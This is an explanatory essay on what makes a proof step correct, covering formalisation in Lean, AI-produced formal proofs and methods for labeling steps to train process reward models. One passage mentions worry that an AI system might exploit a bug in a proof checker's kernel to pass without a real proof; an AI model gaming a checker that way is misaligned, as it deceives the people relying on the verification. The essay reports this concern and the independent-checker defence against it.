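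The skeptic can answer the argument from 4 and 2 with a counterexample, 12. At step 3, she might ask where the extra factor of 2 comes from, and a prover who knows can tell her in a sentence. A grader could fail every step that would make the skeptic ask a question, or only those where the solver would have no answer. Step 3 is borderline under the stricter rule. Under the more lenient rule, it passes if the student saw the reason and fails if the student guessed.

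Larvor is wary of explaining proofs by the doubts they were meant to remove, because people can follow Euclid without knowing whom he wanted to convince. Using an imagined skeptic instead avoids this objection, but someone still has to decide how much the skeptic knows and when she should stop asking questions.

She does have to stop, as Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), showed. Carroll's example came from Euclid, but the odd-number proof works just as well:

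- A: k(k + 1) is even.
- B: If k(k + 1) is even, then 8 divides 4k(k + 1).
- Z: 8 divides 4k(k + 1).

In Carroll's dialogue, the Tortoise accepts A and B but asks why he must accept Z. Achilles replies that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise has him write this down as another premise, C, and then asks why Z follows from A, B and C. Each answer becomes one more premise. Months later, Achilles has written down a thousand and one of them, and several million more remain.

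At some point a reader has to draw the conclusion, and adding a premise that permits her to draw it doesn't help. Even a formal derivation doesn't state a reason for every inference, since the computer applies its rules without needing a line that says they work. So an instruction such as "do not skip steps", which *Not All Proofs Are Equal* gives its reasoning model, can't be followed literally. Anyone who writes it must have some stopping point in mind, whether or not they state it.

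Rav had a related worry that readers could keep inserting intermediate steps between two lines forever. Tatton-Brown answers that each inserted step has to be more evident than the one it helps explain, and that there are only a few levels between a research article and the second week of a degree. This is a good answer to a student who honestly doesn't follow, but it wouldn't satisfy the Tortoise, who refuses a step that is already as simple as possible.

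### The two test steps under each rule

| A step is correct if… | Step 3 with no reason | Step 3 argued from 4 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a derivation of its conclusion exists | Correct | Correct |
| a trained reader can fill it in | Correct | Correct, unless the stated reason has to work |
| the solver's action obeys its controls | Correct, if the reader can tell what the action was | Incorrect |
| someone could prove it in more detail | Depends on the level | Incorrect |
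| the solver's operation produced a ground | Depends on the solver | Incorrect |
| the solver could answer a fair skeptic | Depends on the solver | Incorrect |

Rules that require only that the conclusion follow somehow are lenient about both steps. The other rules reject the step with the bad reason, but a grader needs more information to apply them to step 3, where the reason is missing. None of the rules fails step 3 outright, so a team that wants it to fail has to ask solvers for enough detail that they include such reasons.

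### A valid step and a grader who can't tell

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing whether a step is valid with whether the grader has good evidence that it is. The philosopher Jeremy Avigad, who defends the standard view, distinguishes the two. *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference* quotes his claim that a referee's verdict is right only if a derivation exists, "whether or not the referee recognizes it". *Automated Mathematics and the Reconfiguration of Proof and Labor* (Ochigame, 2023) describes a similar division, in which mathematicians count a proof as valid in principle if every step could be traced back to axioms, but in practice decide by understanding its parts, talking to specialists and relying on peer review.

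A step can be valid even when the grader has little evidence that it is, as when she has only glanced at a long but sound calculation. She can also have excellent evidence for a conclusion and none for the inference that led to it. If she tests step 3 on a few numbers, or reads in a reference solution that 8 always divides n² − 1, she gets evidence that the conclusion is true, but not that the solver had a reason for it.

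The distinction also clarifies the case of the two students who handed in the same three lines. If validity belongs to the written inference, step 3 is either valid in both copies or invalid in both, which leaves open what each student knew. If, as Prawitz holds, validity belongs to the act of inferring, only the student who saw the reason made a valid step. A PRM can't apply Prawitz's standard here because it has to give identical solutions identical scores.

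Labels for training a PRM should therefore describe the written step, and they could record separately whether the step is invalid or just not justified by the written reasoning. Huang and Yang's verifier makes a similar distinction by reporting justification gaps, but OpenAI's label "Bad" covers both cases.

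## What has formalisation shown about the steps people skip?

According to the standard view of rigor, a correct informal proof needs only routine work to become a formal derivation. Formalisation tests this view, because anyone who rewrites a proof for a proof assistant has to supply every reason its author left out. Mathematicians have formalised several long and difficult proofs, and in 2026 AI systems began doing it much faster.

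### How a proof assistant checks a proof

The core of a proof assistant is a small program called the kernel, which checks every inference in a complete formal derivation. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that every proof in Lean has to pass the kernel before it counts.

People rarely write these derivations themselves. They write a shorter script, and programs called tactics search for the inferences between its lines. A tactic can search in any way, because the kernel checks whatever it finds. A faulty tactic may fail to find a proof, but a sound kernel will reject any invalid proof it produces.

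Users also draw on results that other people have already proved. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Lean's main library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. Someone who needs a standard inequality can cite it from Mathlib without proving it again.

The odd-number proof, which shows that 8 divides n² − 1 whenever n is odd, uses all three parts.

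1. Mathlib defines an odd number as one of the form 2k + 1, so the script can take k directly from the assumption that n is odd.
2. A tactic called `ring` proves that n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1) by expanding both sides and comparing them.
3. The script still has to show that 8 divides 4k(k + 1).

The obvious tactic to try on the last line is `omega`, which handles linear integer arithmetic. This arithmetic allows adding variables, multiplying them by fixed numbers, comparing them and testing whether a fixed number divides them, but not multiplying two variables together. When `omega` reaches k(k + 1), it replaces the product with a new variable m, which could be any integer. The goal is then to prove that 8 always divides 4m, which is false when m is 1.

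Expanding the product to k² + k doesn't help. The tactic then treats k² as a new variable s, and the proof requires s + k to be even. Nothing in linear arithmetic connects s with k, so s could be 1 while k is 0, which makes s + k odd.

The user therefore has to supply the reason that step 3 left out, which takes only one line because Mathlib already has a theorem that k(k + 1) is even. Once the script cites that theorem, `omega` can write k(k + 1) as 2m and finish the proof.

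The same tactic proves "8 and 3 divide p² − 1, so 24 divides p² − 1" without help, because the inference is linear. It rejects the inference that 8 divides a number whenever 4 and 2 do. Lean accepts the step about 24 whether or not the writer knew why it followed, since all it requires is that a derivation exists and a tactic finds it.

### How much longer is a formal proof?

N. G. de Bruijn started Automath, one of the first systems for checking proofs, in 1967. Ochigame reports that de Bruijn got the idea partly from having to check a long, repetitive proof in combinatorics. The de Bruijn factor, named after him, is the ratio of a formal text's length to the length of its informal original.

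Freek Wiedijk measured this factor for several texts in *The De Bruijn Factor* (2000) and found it was about 4. He compressed the files before comparing them so that long names and blank space wouldn't count. One of the texts was Edmund Landau's textbook on the number systems, which spells out almost everything. A factor of 4 therefore probably understates how much a typical research paper omits.

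The factor also depends on which informal text one starts from. In *Formalizing Polynomial Laws and the Universal Divided Power Algebra*, Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández (2025) formalised part of a theory that takes 15 pages to summarise in one book and over 100 pages to set out in full in research papers. Their unfinished formalisation ran to about 10,500 lines of Lean code. If a printed page holds 45 lines, that is about 16 times the length of the summary but only about twice the length of the papers.

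Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows the same problem on a larger scale. The proof was 129 pages long, including a companion paper he wrote with Richard Taylor. The Lean proof that Anthropic released in 2026 has 13 million lines, or more than 2,000 for each printed line. But Wiles cited many earlier theorems that weren't in Mathlib, so the Lean proof had to include them too. If it covered, say, 3,000 pages of literature, the ratio would be closer to 100.

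Some of the remaining length comes from the way AI systems write. About 2.5 million of the 13 million lines are software-generated boilerplate. Hales describes an AI-written formalisation about packing spheres in 24 dimensions that people pruned from about 500,000 lines to 200,000. The most extreme case is Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with Claude in November 2026, which had 17 million lines of Lean. A version with 76,000 lines followed five days later, and Michael Rubinstein describes it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The first version is more than 200 times as long as the second, so the length of a formal proof is a poor measure of how many steps people would skip.

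Working time may be a better measure of the difficulty. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, estimate that formalising a proof typically takes five to ten times longer than writing it. Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years to formalise. These figures describe human work, whereas Claude took 11 days to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem.

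### Can a rule define an obvious step?

A proof assistant has to accept some steps without further detail, or its users would have to write out every inference. It can't accept all valid steps, because no program can decide for every inference in first-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some") whether it is valid. So designers have looked for a narrower class of steps that a program can recognise and a person would call obvious.

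The logician Martin Davis proposed a definition of an obvious inference in *Obvious Logical Inferences* (1981). One first writes the premises and the denial of the conclusion as a list of simple clauses. The inference is obvious if one can then reach a contradiction by replacing the variables in each clause with particular terms, only once per clause. "Every prime above 2 is odd, and 7 is a prime above 2, so 7 is odd" passes because it uses the general premise once, for the number 7.

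Suppose that a < b, b < c and c < d. Anyone can see that a < d, but proving it takes two applications of the rule that x < y and y < z imply x < z. The first gives a < c and the second gives a < d, so the inference is not obvious by Davis's definition.

The definition can also be too broad. The rules and starting digits of a Sudoku puzzle can be written as a long list of statements about particular cells. These statements have no variables to replace, so every digit that the puzzle forces counts as an obvious consequence of the starting position, even if a person might need an hour to find it.

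In *Obvious Inferences* (1987), Piotr Rudnicki proposed his own class of obvious inferences, compared it with other definitions and gave a procedure for recognising such inferences. He worked on Mizar, a proof assistant whose checker accepts a step if it can derive the step from the earlier lines the user cites, and he was interested in using such checkers to teach logic and mathematics. A checker used for teaching can be too strong as well as too weak, since a very strong one accepts steps that a student's classmates can't follow.

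Both definitions apply after someone has chosen the premises. This matters for the odd-number proof, because the missing reason in step 3 is obvious by Davis's definition if the reader starts with these facts:

- every integer is even or odd
- the number after an odd number is even
- a product is even if its first factor is even
- a product is even if its second factor is even

The proof that k(k + 1) is even uses each of them once. But a reader of step 3 has to pick them out of everything she knows about numbers, and Davis's definition doesn't measure how hard that is.

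Tactics differ from people in both directions too. `omega` can't see that k(k + 1) is even, which most mathematicians would consider too easy to mention. Yet a complete procedure for linear integer arithmetic will quickly show that no integers x and y satisfy both

27 ≤ 11x + 13y ≤ 45 and −10 ≤ 7x − 9y ≤ 4.

Few people would call this obvious. The fractions x = y = 1.5 satisfy both conditions, so a person has to rule out integer solutions case by case. Whether a tactic can fill a gap is therefore weak evidence about whether a reader can.

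### What the large projects found

In December 2020, Peter Scholze, who disputes Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture, asked for a formal check of a difficult theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. The theorem concerns liquid vector spaces, which let mathematicians use algebraic methods in parts of analysis. Scholze doubted that anyone else had worked through the details of the proof. Members of the resulting project, the Liquid Tensor Experiment, checked the part that worried him within about six months, and Ochigame reports that a team of more than twenty completed the formalisation in 2022.

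The theorem was correct, and in *Half a year of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2021), Scholze reported that the proof had only the usual small imprecisions, though one had briefly worried him. The proof groups objects and measures the size of a group by the greatest lower bound of its members' sizes. A group may have no member of exactly that size, just as the positive numbers have 0 as their greatest lower bound but no smallest member. The written proof did not account for this. The repair needed only minor changes, but Scholze thought an informal check would probably have missed the problem.

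This was an inferential gap in Fallis's sense, because the proof relied on something that isn't always true, but it could be fixed. The team also replaced a construction that the original proof had quoted from the literature with a simpler explicit one.

Other gaps have required more mathematics. In *A corrected quantitative version of the Morse lemma* (2019), Gouëzel and Shchur repaired a gap in Shchur's earlier proof of a theorem about how far an inefficient path can stray from the shortest one in certain curved spaces. The theorem survived, but the missing part was not routine. Repairing it took a new argument, which they also checked by computer.

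The human-led project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem found an older mistake. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads the project, suggested formalising divided powers, which are among the tools behind Wiles's proof. *A Formalization of Divided Powers in Lean* (Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández, 2025) describes them as substitutes for xⁿ/n! in number systems where dividing by n! isn't possible. The definition consists of rules that such fractions would obey. For example, doubling x²/2 gives x², so twice the second divided power of x must equal x², a rule that requires no division.

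In 1965 Norbert Roby constructed the most general system of this kind. Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández explain that his construction contained a mistake, but that Pierre Berthelot and Arthur Ogus had already sketched another proof that avoids it. The theory was therefore safe, but anyone who relied on Roby's own argument was relying on a step that didn't work. Number theorists usually treat the construction as a black box, so they have little reason to reread it. The abstract of Buzzard's (2025) talk *Formalizing Fermat* lists the holes his project found in old mathematics among its unexpected consequences.

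Most of the gaps in the divided-powers work were much duller. In one place, the theory takes the intersection of a family of sets that all lie inside a set I. If the family is empty, the usual definition gives the entire number system, but the result should be I. The Lean code therefore intersects the result with I. In other places, mathematicians treat two slightly different constructions as the same object, and the code has to translate between them. Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández call such details "invisible mathematics".

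Claude's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem turned up no comparable mistake in the literature. Buzzard compiled the code himself and wrote in his Xena blog post *FLT* (2026) that it faithfully follows the early papers on the proof and adds nothing mathematically. He was already 99.9% sure that the theorem was right before the formalisation.

Claude also made mistakes along the way. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how a team of Claude agents wrote intermediate statements and usually had other agents review them before anyone tried to prove them. One reviewer approved a lemma by cancelling a multiplication from both sides of an equation, which isn't always valid. On a clock face, for instance, doubling 1 and doubling 7 both give 2. Another agent objected, and the reviewer found the error when it rechecked its argument. Separately, a false lemma passed review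 because the reviewer had argued for one case without computing it. A second agent computed it and found a counterexample.

The kernel would have rejected any proof of either lemma, so the theorem was never at risk. But the agents read the statements informally, as a grader does, and approved false ones for reasons that looked sound.

None of these projects overturned the theorem it set out to check. This is weaker evidence about mathematics in general, because people tend to formalise famous theorems, whose proofs experts have usually studied carefully. Klowden and Tao write that minor and major mistakes are common in the literature. Buzzard expects formalisation to expose incomplete arguments in his own field, where some papers assume results that are "known to the experts".

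Formalisation can also fail to settle whether a gap can be filled. The Lean team studying Mochizuki's proof couldn't get from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12, but that doesn't show that nobody can. To refute a step, someone has to find a counterexample or derive a contradiction from it.

### What a formal check leaves open

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an AI model, about 45% of them with some Lean code. It then withdrew three because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code, according to Buzzard's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026). Lean's kernel reliably catches sign errors that make a step false. But the three withdrawals don't give an error rate for the other unformalised papers, because they count only the errors found so far.

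A paper can come with Lean code that doesn't check its main result. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't include a statement of the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper, so the argument from there to the conjecture exists only in ordinary prose, and OpenAI had never claimed otherwise.

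Even when the code does state the main theorem, someone has to check that the formal statement means what the author intended. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. It looks right, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

This mistake would do little harm, since nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. Suppose someone wants to state that 8 divides a − b for certain natural numbers a and b, but confuses which is larger. Because 8 divides 0, Lean will accept a proof that has nothing to do with the intended claim.

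Checking a statement can take a lot of work. Mathematicians had to write thousands of lines of Lean before they could define Scholze's perfectoid spaces. Ochigame describes how they compared the code closely with Scholze's paper to make sure it defined the same objects.

The classification of finite simple groups is a harder case. In 2026, the company Axiom announced that its AI system had produced a formally verified proof of this theorem. The meaning of the formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions. He considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is right.

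That evidence rules out some mistakes but not others. If a faulty definition had removed a finite simple group from the list, the theorem would be false and could not be proved. But if a faulty definition had added something to the list, every finite simple group would still be on it, and the theorem could still be proved.

The Riemann hypothesis was easier to check in this respect. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of it, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had reported in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to fit Alpöge's argument. When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof, they reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that two independent programs had confirmed that his code proved exactly this statement. Sutherland (2026) found in *Verification files for the Lean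 proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms.

People also have to trust the kernel. Breitner recalls a short spike in 2026 in the number of bugs found in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers, because AI models had become good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit such a bug to avoid writing a real proof, though Breitner hadn't seen one do so without being asked. The communities addressed this by running several independent checkers on the Riemann proof. Breitner had written one of these checkers, which comes with a formal proof that it can't accept an invalid proof, assuming set theory is consistent.

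A proof can pass all these checks without helping anyone understand why the theorem is true. Thurston wrote that when he read a paper in a familiar field, he concentrated on the thoughts between the lines and often found the formal details redundant, like a 16-page manual for a toaster. The code for the Riemann proof gives readers every inference but doesn't indicate which ones matter. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof within a day and left explaining its new ideas to later work.

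## Can a proof assistant label steps written in ordinary language?

A proof assistant checks code, so it can't directly grade steps written in ordinary language. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) has a model write a line of Lean code alongside each sentence of a proof, and counts the sentence as correct if Lean accepts the line. It then trains verifiers on the labeled sentences alone, so they can grade proofs that come without code.

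### How LeanPRM labels a proof

The team started from about 17,800 existing Lean theorem statements, mostly in algebra, inequalities and number theory. A Claude model wrote one proof attempt for each. The prompt required every sentence to describe exactly what its line of code does, and the sentences together had to read as a complete proof without the code.

The model got no feedback from Lean while it wrote, because the researchers wanted to keep its mistakes. If it had seen error messages, it would have fixed the mistakes or given up. Unlike the PRMBench researchers, they never asked the model to make mistakes.

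Lean then runs the code and finds the first line that fails. The sentences before that line get the label "correct", and the sentence paired with it and every later sentence get "incorrect". A second model reads the steps and Lean's output and chooses one of four verdicts:

- the proof is correct, because Lean accepted it and the sentences match the code
- the mathematics goes wrong at the first failing step
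- only the code is at fault, in which case the model may try once to patch it without changing the mathematics
- the attempt is unusable, for example because the sentences and the code describe different arguments

When an attempt stops too early, its last step counts as a mathematical error. One such proof ends at step 19 with "Let S denote the sum of all the a_i". This step only introduces a name, but it is labeled "incorrect" because nothing follows it. OpenAI's labelers also counted omissions as errors in the last line, but in their examples the solver had claimed to be finished.

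After filtering, the dataset has 10,634 proofs with 152,005 steps, all labeled without human annotators. Of these proofs, 6,370 are correct and 4,264 contain an error.

### Errors of encoding and errors of mathematics

Suppose the task is to prove that 2ᵈ − 1 divides 2ⁿ − 1 whenever d divides n. For example, 3 divides 63 when d = 2 and n = 6. One attempt wrote n = dk and used the fact that x − y divides xᵏ − yᵏ, with x = 2ᵈ and y = 1. The proof is valid, but the line of code cited the library theorem in a form that the installed version of Mathlib didn't accept. Lean rejected the line, and the last three steps of the proof were labeled "incorrect".

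An encoding error is a fault in the formal code rather than in the reasoning it translates. A mathematical error is in the original sentence, as when a solver infers that a number is divisible by 8 because it is divisible by 4 and by 2. *ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026) points out that a formal check of a sound argument can fail in two ways. The code may misstate the claim, or it may state the claim correctly but the proving program may not be good enough to prove it.

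Step 3 of the odd-number proof shows why encoding errors and mathematical errors are hard to separate. Suppose the first model writes "Hence 8 divides n² − 1" and pairs it with the tactic `omega`. Lean rejects the line because `omega` can't prove that k(k + 1) is even. The second model could reasonably call this a misuse of automation (an encoding error) or an unjustified assumption (a mathematical error). If the first model had instead cited Mathlib's theorem that k(k + 1) is even, Lean would have accepted the line. The sentence is the same in both cases, and the verifier being trained is not shown the code that determined its label.

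### How often the labels are wrong

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues audited their labels with another Claude model, Opus 5, which judged the proofs without seeing the labels. Before the final round of filtering, it gave usable answers on 99 proofs. Its verdict differed from the label on 1 of the 52 proofs labeled correct, and it found no error in 20 of the 47 labeled incorrect.

In a second audit, the judge read the first rejected step in each of 180 proofs, 30 for each of six error types. It had to decide whether the step was true and adequately justified.

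| Type of error | Kind | Steps judged sound |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rewrite direction | Encoding | 28 of 30 |
| Theorem misapplication | Encoding | 26 of 30 |
| Other | Encoding | 26 of 30 |
| Automation misuse | Encoding | 23 of 30 |
| Unjustified assumption | Mathematics | 13 of 30 |
| Invalid inequality bound | Mathematics | 13 of 30 |

The judge accepted between 77% and 93% of the steps in the encoding classes. The researchers therefore removed every proof whose first failure was in one of these classes, a little over a third of the proofs with errors. They kept the mathematical classes, although the judge accepted 43% of the steps it checked from the two largest. They think most of these accepted steps are sound, but their code failed and the second model misclassified them.

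The two largest classes account for about half of the remaining errors. If the audit's rate is right, at least a fifth of the flawed proofs in the finished dataset have a first "incorrect" step that the judge would accept. This estimate is rough because, with 30 steps per class, the audit's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 61%. The judge is also a language model with its own tolerance for gaps, so some of these cases may reflect disagreement over how much justification a step needs.

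One of the paper's examples seems to be a mislabeled step. The problem is to show that any 1985 different whole numbers with no prime factor above 25 include four whose product is a fourth power. There are nine primes below 25, so each number has one of 2⁹ = 512 patterns of odd and even exponents, and the product of two numbers with the same pattern is a square. Step 5 is an induction argument that any n such numbers contain at least (n − 512)/2 separate pairs with matching patterns. If n is more than 512, two of the numbers share a pattern, so the solver sets them aside and repeats the argument with the remaining n − 2. Lean rejected the code for this step, and the second model classified the step as an unjustified assumption.

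But the induction works, because one pair plus (n − 2 − 512)/2 more makes (n − 512)/2. The problem seems to be that the code counts the square roots of the products instead of the pairs, and different pairs can have the same root. For example, 1 × 16 and 2 × 8 both have the root 4. This problem doesn't affect the prose until step 6, where Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol first objected. One sentence can fix it there, because two separate pairs with the same root s already have a combined product of s⁴.

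These audits suggest that Lean's acceptance of a step is much better evidence that the step is correct than its rejection is that the step is wrong. Lean accepts a line only if the line proves its formal claim, but a line can fail for many reasons, most of them unrelated to whether the original sentence is true. The "incorrect" labels therefore depend on a language model's classification of why the code failed. If a sound step is mislabeled "incorrect", every later step in the proof gets the same label. A verifier trained on such labels may learn to reject sound steps that are hard to write in Lean, such as a whole induction in one sentence.

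### LeanPRM against PRM800K

To test the labels, the researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters, on LeanPRM and another on OpenAI's human-labeled PRM800K. Both copies had 500 updates of reinforcement learning, with rewards for matching the labels. The table gives their scores out of 100. Each benchmark measures accuracy differently, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

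| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on PRM800K | Trained on LeanPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| *ProcessBench* | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

LeanPRM-Bench consists of 200 proofs that the team held back from training, and a verifier's score is the share of proofs in which it labels every step correctly. The LeanPRM verifier's large lead here is the least informative result in the table because the same models and procedure produced both the test and the training data. A verifier can therefore score well partly by learning patterns specific to that procedure. For instance, the benchmark includes the unfinished proof that ends by naming S, and four commercial models accepted its last step.

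The other four benchmarks are better evidence, and the LeanPRM verifier did better on three of them. IMO-GradingBench, which has human grades for olympiad proofs, is probably the most relevant, because a grade for the whole proof doesn't depend on where anyone marked the first error. The advantage was smaller when the verifiers chose among proofs. From 16 attempts at each olympiad problem, the LeanPRM verifier picked a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the PRM800K verifier and 32.4% for random choice.

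PRM800K and LeanPRM also differ in both their content and the source of their labels. PRM800K contains solutions to problems with a final answer, while LeanPRM contains proofs, and three of the five benchmarks consist largely or entirely of proofs. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say that they didn't train a verifier on the same proofs with labels from a language model. They therefore can't tell how much of the gain comes from Lean's labels and how much from training on proofs.

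### Why didn't LeanPRM help on *ProcessBench*?

Training on PRM800K raised the *ProcessBench* score by almost 9 points, but training on LeanPRM barely changed it. A larger model with 8 billion parameters also gained nothing from LeanPRM, scoring 79.5 before training and 79.3 after.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suspect that different conventions explain most of the gap. LeanPRM marks the first step that isn't justified, even if it is true. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. A verifier that has learned LeanPRM's convention should therefore flag errors too early on *ProcessBench*.

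A longer training run gives some support for this. The verifier flagged a step before the one that human experts had marked 158 times after 532 updates, 236 times after 1,282, and 379 times after 1,332. The researchers caution that only the last two versions share training data and that they haven't tested the explanation directly. Testing it would require reading the early flags to see whether they fall on true but unjustified steps.

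Mislabeled steps could produce the same pattern, since a verifier that has learned to reject sound steps will also flag errors too early. PRM800K gives another reason for doubt. Because of OpenAI's pencil-and-paper rule, it doesn't follow the *ProcessBench* convention either, but training on it helped a great deal. The researchers' other explanation may matter more than they think. *ProcessBench* has many short solutions like those in PRM800K, and LeanPRM has none.

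### FoVer: learning from formal steps

In *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoided mismatches between sentences and code by leaving out the sentences. Using their method, FoVer, they had small models solve logic puzzles and school-level word problems in formal notation, labeled 40,000 of the steps by computer, and trained PRMs on them. They then tested whether the PRMs had become better at grading prose.

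A step in FoVer is one line of a formal solution. Suppose the premises are A, "if A then B" and "if B then C". A solver first derives B, then derives C but cites "if A then B" as the reason. C does follow from the premises, but not from the ones this step uses, so Z3, a program that tests logical formulas, marks the step incorrect. FoVer can therefore catch a correct conclusion with a wrong reason, as long as the solver has to name the reason.

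For the word problems, FoVer used the proof assistant Isabelle to check each line separately, assuming the other lines were true. This amounts to error carried forward, which LeanPRM doesn't allow. But if an earlier mistake contradicts the conditions of the problem, anything follows from the contradiction, so Isabelle could accept a later line that makes no sense.

Reasoning that doesn't fit the formal notation never reaches the training data. Kamoi and colleagues discarded solutions with invalid syntax and, to keep the checking simple, left out logic problems that involve temporary assumptions, such as proofs by contradiction. A PRM trained this way has to rely on its original training to judge the kinds of reasoning that were left out.

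The training still helped the PRMs grade steps written in prose. On *ProcessBench*, the researchers measured how often a PRM gives a randomly chosen correct step a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. The average rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for a PRM based on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 75.9% to 85.8% for one based on Qwen 2.5 7B. When the two PRMs had to pick the best of seven solutions on four collections of mathematics problems, they improved by less than 2 points on average.

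FoVer's success on *ProcessBench* is compatible with LeanPRM's failure there because the two were measured differently. Kamoi and colleagues measured only whether correct steps rank above incorrect ones, so a PRM isn't penalized for giving every step a lower score. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues measured whether the verifier stops at exactly the right step, which depends on how strict it is.

FoVer may also make PRMs stricter. In one example, a solver looks for a whole number x between 4.2 and 245/45 and rounds the upper limit, 5.444…, to 5.44. The rounding is harmless because x is 5 either way. The Llama-based PRM gave this step a score of 1.00 before the training and 0.68 after. Kamoi and colleagues chose this example to show a possible side effect and don't report how common it is.

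### Safe: checking steps when a solution is scored

LeanPRM and FoVer use formal tools only to prepare training data, whereas *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses Lean on each new solution. A language model splits the prose into logical steps. GPT-4o then writes a Lean statement that would support each step, and another model tries up to 16 times to prove it.

The Lean statement doesn't always cover everything in the step. In one example, a shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and the solver concludes that it originally cost $36. The Lean statement assumes that the sale price is 0.4 times the original price, and the proof has to show that the original price is 36. Lean therefore confirms the division, but it doesn't check the translation of "60% off" into multiplying by 0.4, which a language model has already done.

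Safe assigns each step one of four states: it needs no check, GPT-4o couldn't formalise it, Lean accepted a proof, or the prover failed. Because steps that can't be formalised have their own state, Safe doesn't automatically count them as wrong. This helps with geometry and combinatorics, which can be hard to state in Lean. A small neural network estimates from the sequence of states whether the solution is right, and Safe combines this estimate with the score from an ordinary PRM.

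Liu and colleagues did not reject every unproved step, because a step's proof status is an unreliable sign of whether it is correct. Of 43,652 steps, GPT-4o turned 30,809 into valid Lean statements, and the prover proved 25,017 of those. Proved steps came from solutions with the right final answer 56.7% of the time, compared with 40.4% for steps where the prover failed. The difference is real but far too small for either result to show whether a step is correct.

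The effect on selection was also modest. When Llama 3.1 wrote five solutions to each of 500 competition problems, the best single PRM chose a correct answer for 58.1% of the problems, and Safe did so for 60.0%. Combining that PRM with an outcome-trained reward model gave 59.6% without using Lean. With solutions from a different model, Safe's lead over the same combination was larger, at 52.4% to 50.1%. These models and the prover are now well out of date, so a current version would probably formalise and prove more of the steps.

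### When the code is better than the sentence

Even a better prover can pass a faulty step, because it may prove the step's conclusion another way. In the earlier example, the solver infers that 8 divides n² − 1 because 4 and 2 do. If the Lean statement includes the earlier result n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1), a good prover will prove the conclusion from that, without using the solver's reason. Testing the reason requires a Lean statement that any number divisible by both 4 and 2 is divisible by 8, which no sound prover can prove.

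Translation can also remove a mistake before Lean checks the step. In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) built a system that translates students' proofs into Lean and gives them feedback, and used it in a university linear algebra course. Human experts reviewed the results. Of 1,020 correct steps with faithful translations, the system rejected only 40, partly because the researchers had prepared a library of useful lemmas for the course's problems. But 22 of the 117 incorrect steps had unfaithful translations. A common cause was a small slip, such as a missing transpose, that left the student multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. A statement containing such a product doesn't compile in Lean, so the translating model kept revising the statement until it did, which corrected the student's mistake.

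LeanPRM partly avoids this problem because one model writes the sentence and the code together and can't revise either after seeing an error message. But this means the method works only on proofs written for the purpose. *LeanTutor* (2026), which describes an earlier tutoring system that also matched each sentence with one line of code, warns that this generally won't scale to more complicated proofs.

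For proofs that already exist, a grader can check the translation into Lean before relying on Lean's result. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) splits each step into smaller inferences and has a model compare every Lean statement with the original claim. The system uses Lean's result as evidence only if the two match closely enough. On 350 olympiad-style problems, it correctly identified the first error, or the absence of one, in 81.4% of proofs, compared with 72.3% when GPT-5.4 judged the proofs directly. Some of that gain may come from splitting the steps, which would help a grader even without Lean. A language model still judges whether each Lean statement matches the original claim, so Lean's result on a prose step can be no more reliable than that model's reading of the prose.

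## Is a step correct if it leads to the right answer?

Researchers can also label steps without reading them or translating them into Lean. To compute a Monte Carlo label, a program cuts a solution off after some step, has a model finish it several times, and counts how often the final answer is right. The method is practical for labeling millions of steps, but it relies on the assumption that a step is correct if it leads to the right answer.

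### How Monte Carlo labels work

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a step as its "potential to deduce the correct answer". To estimate this, they gave a model the problem and the solution up to that step, and had it write N continuations. If c of them end in the known answer, the step can get either of two labels:

soft label = c/N

hard label = 1 if c is at least 1, and 0 if c = 0

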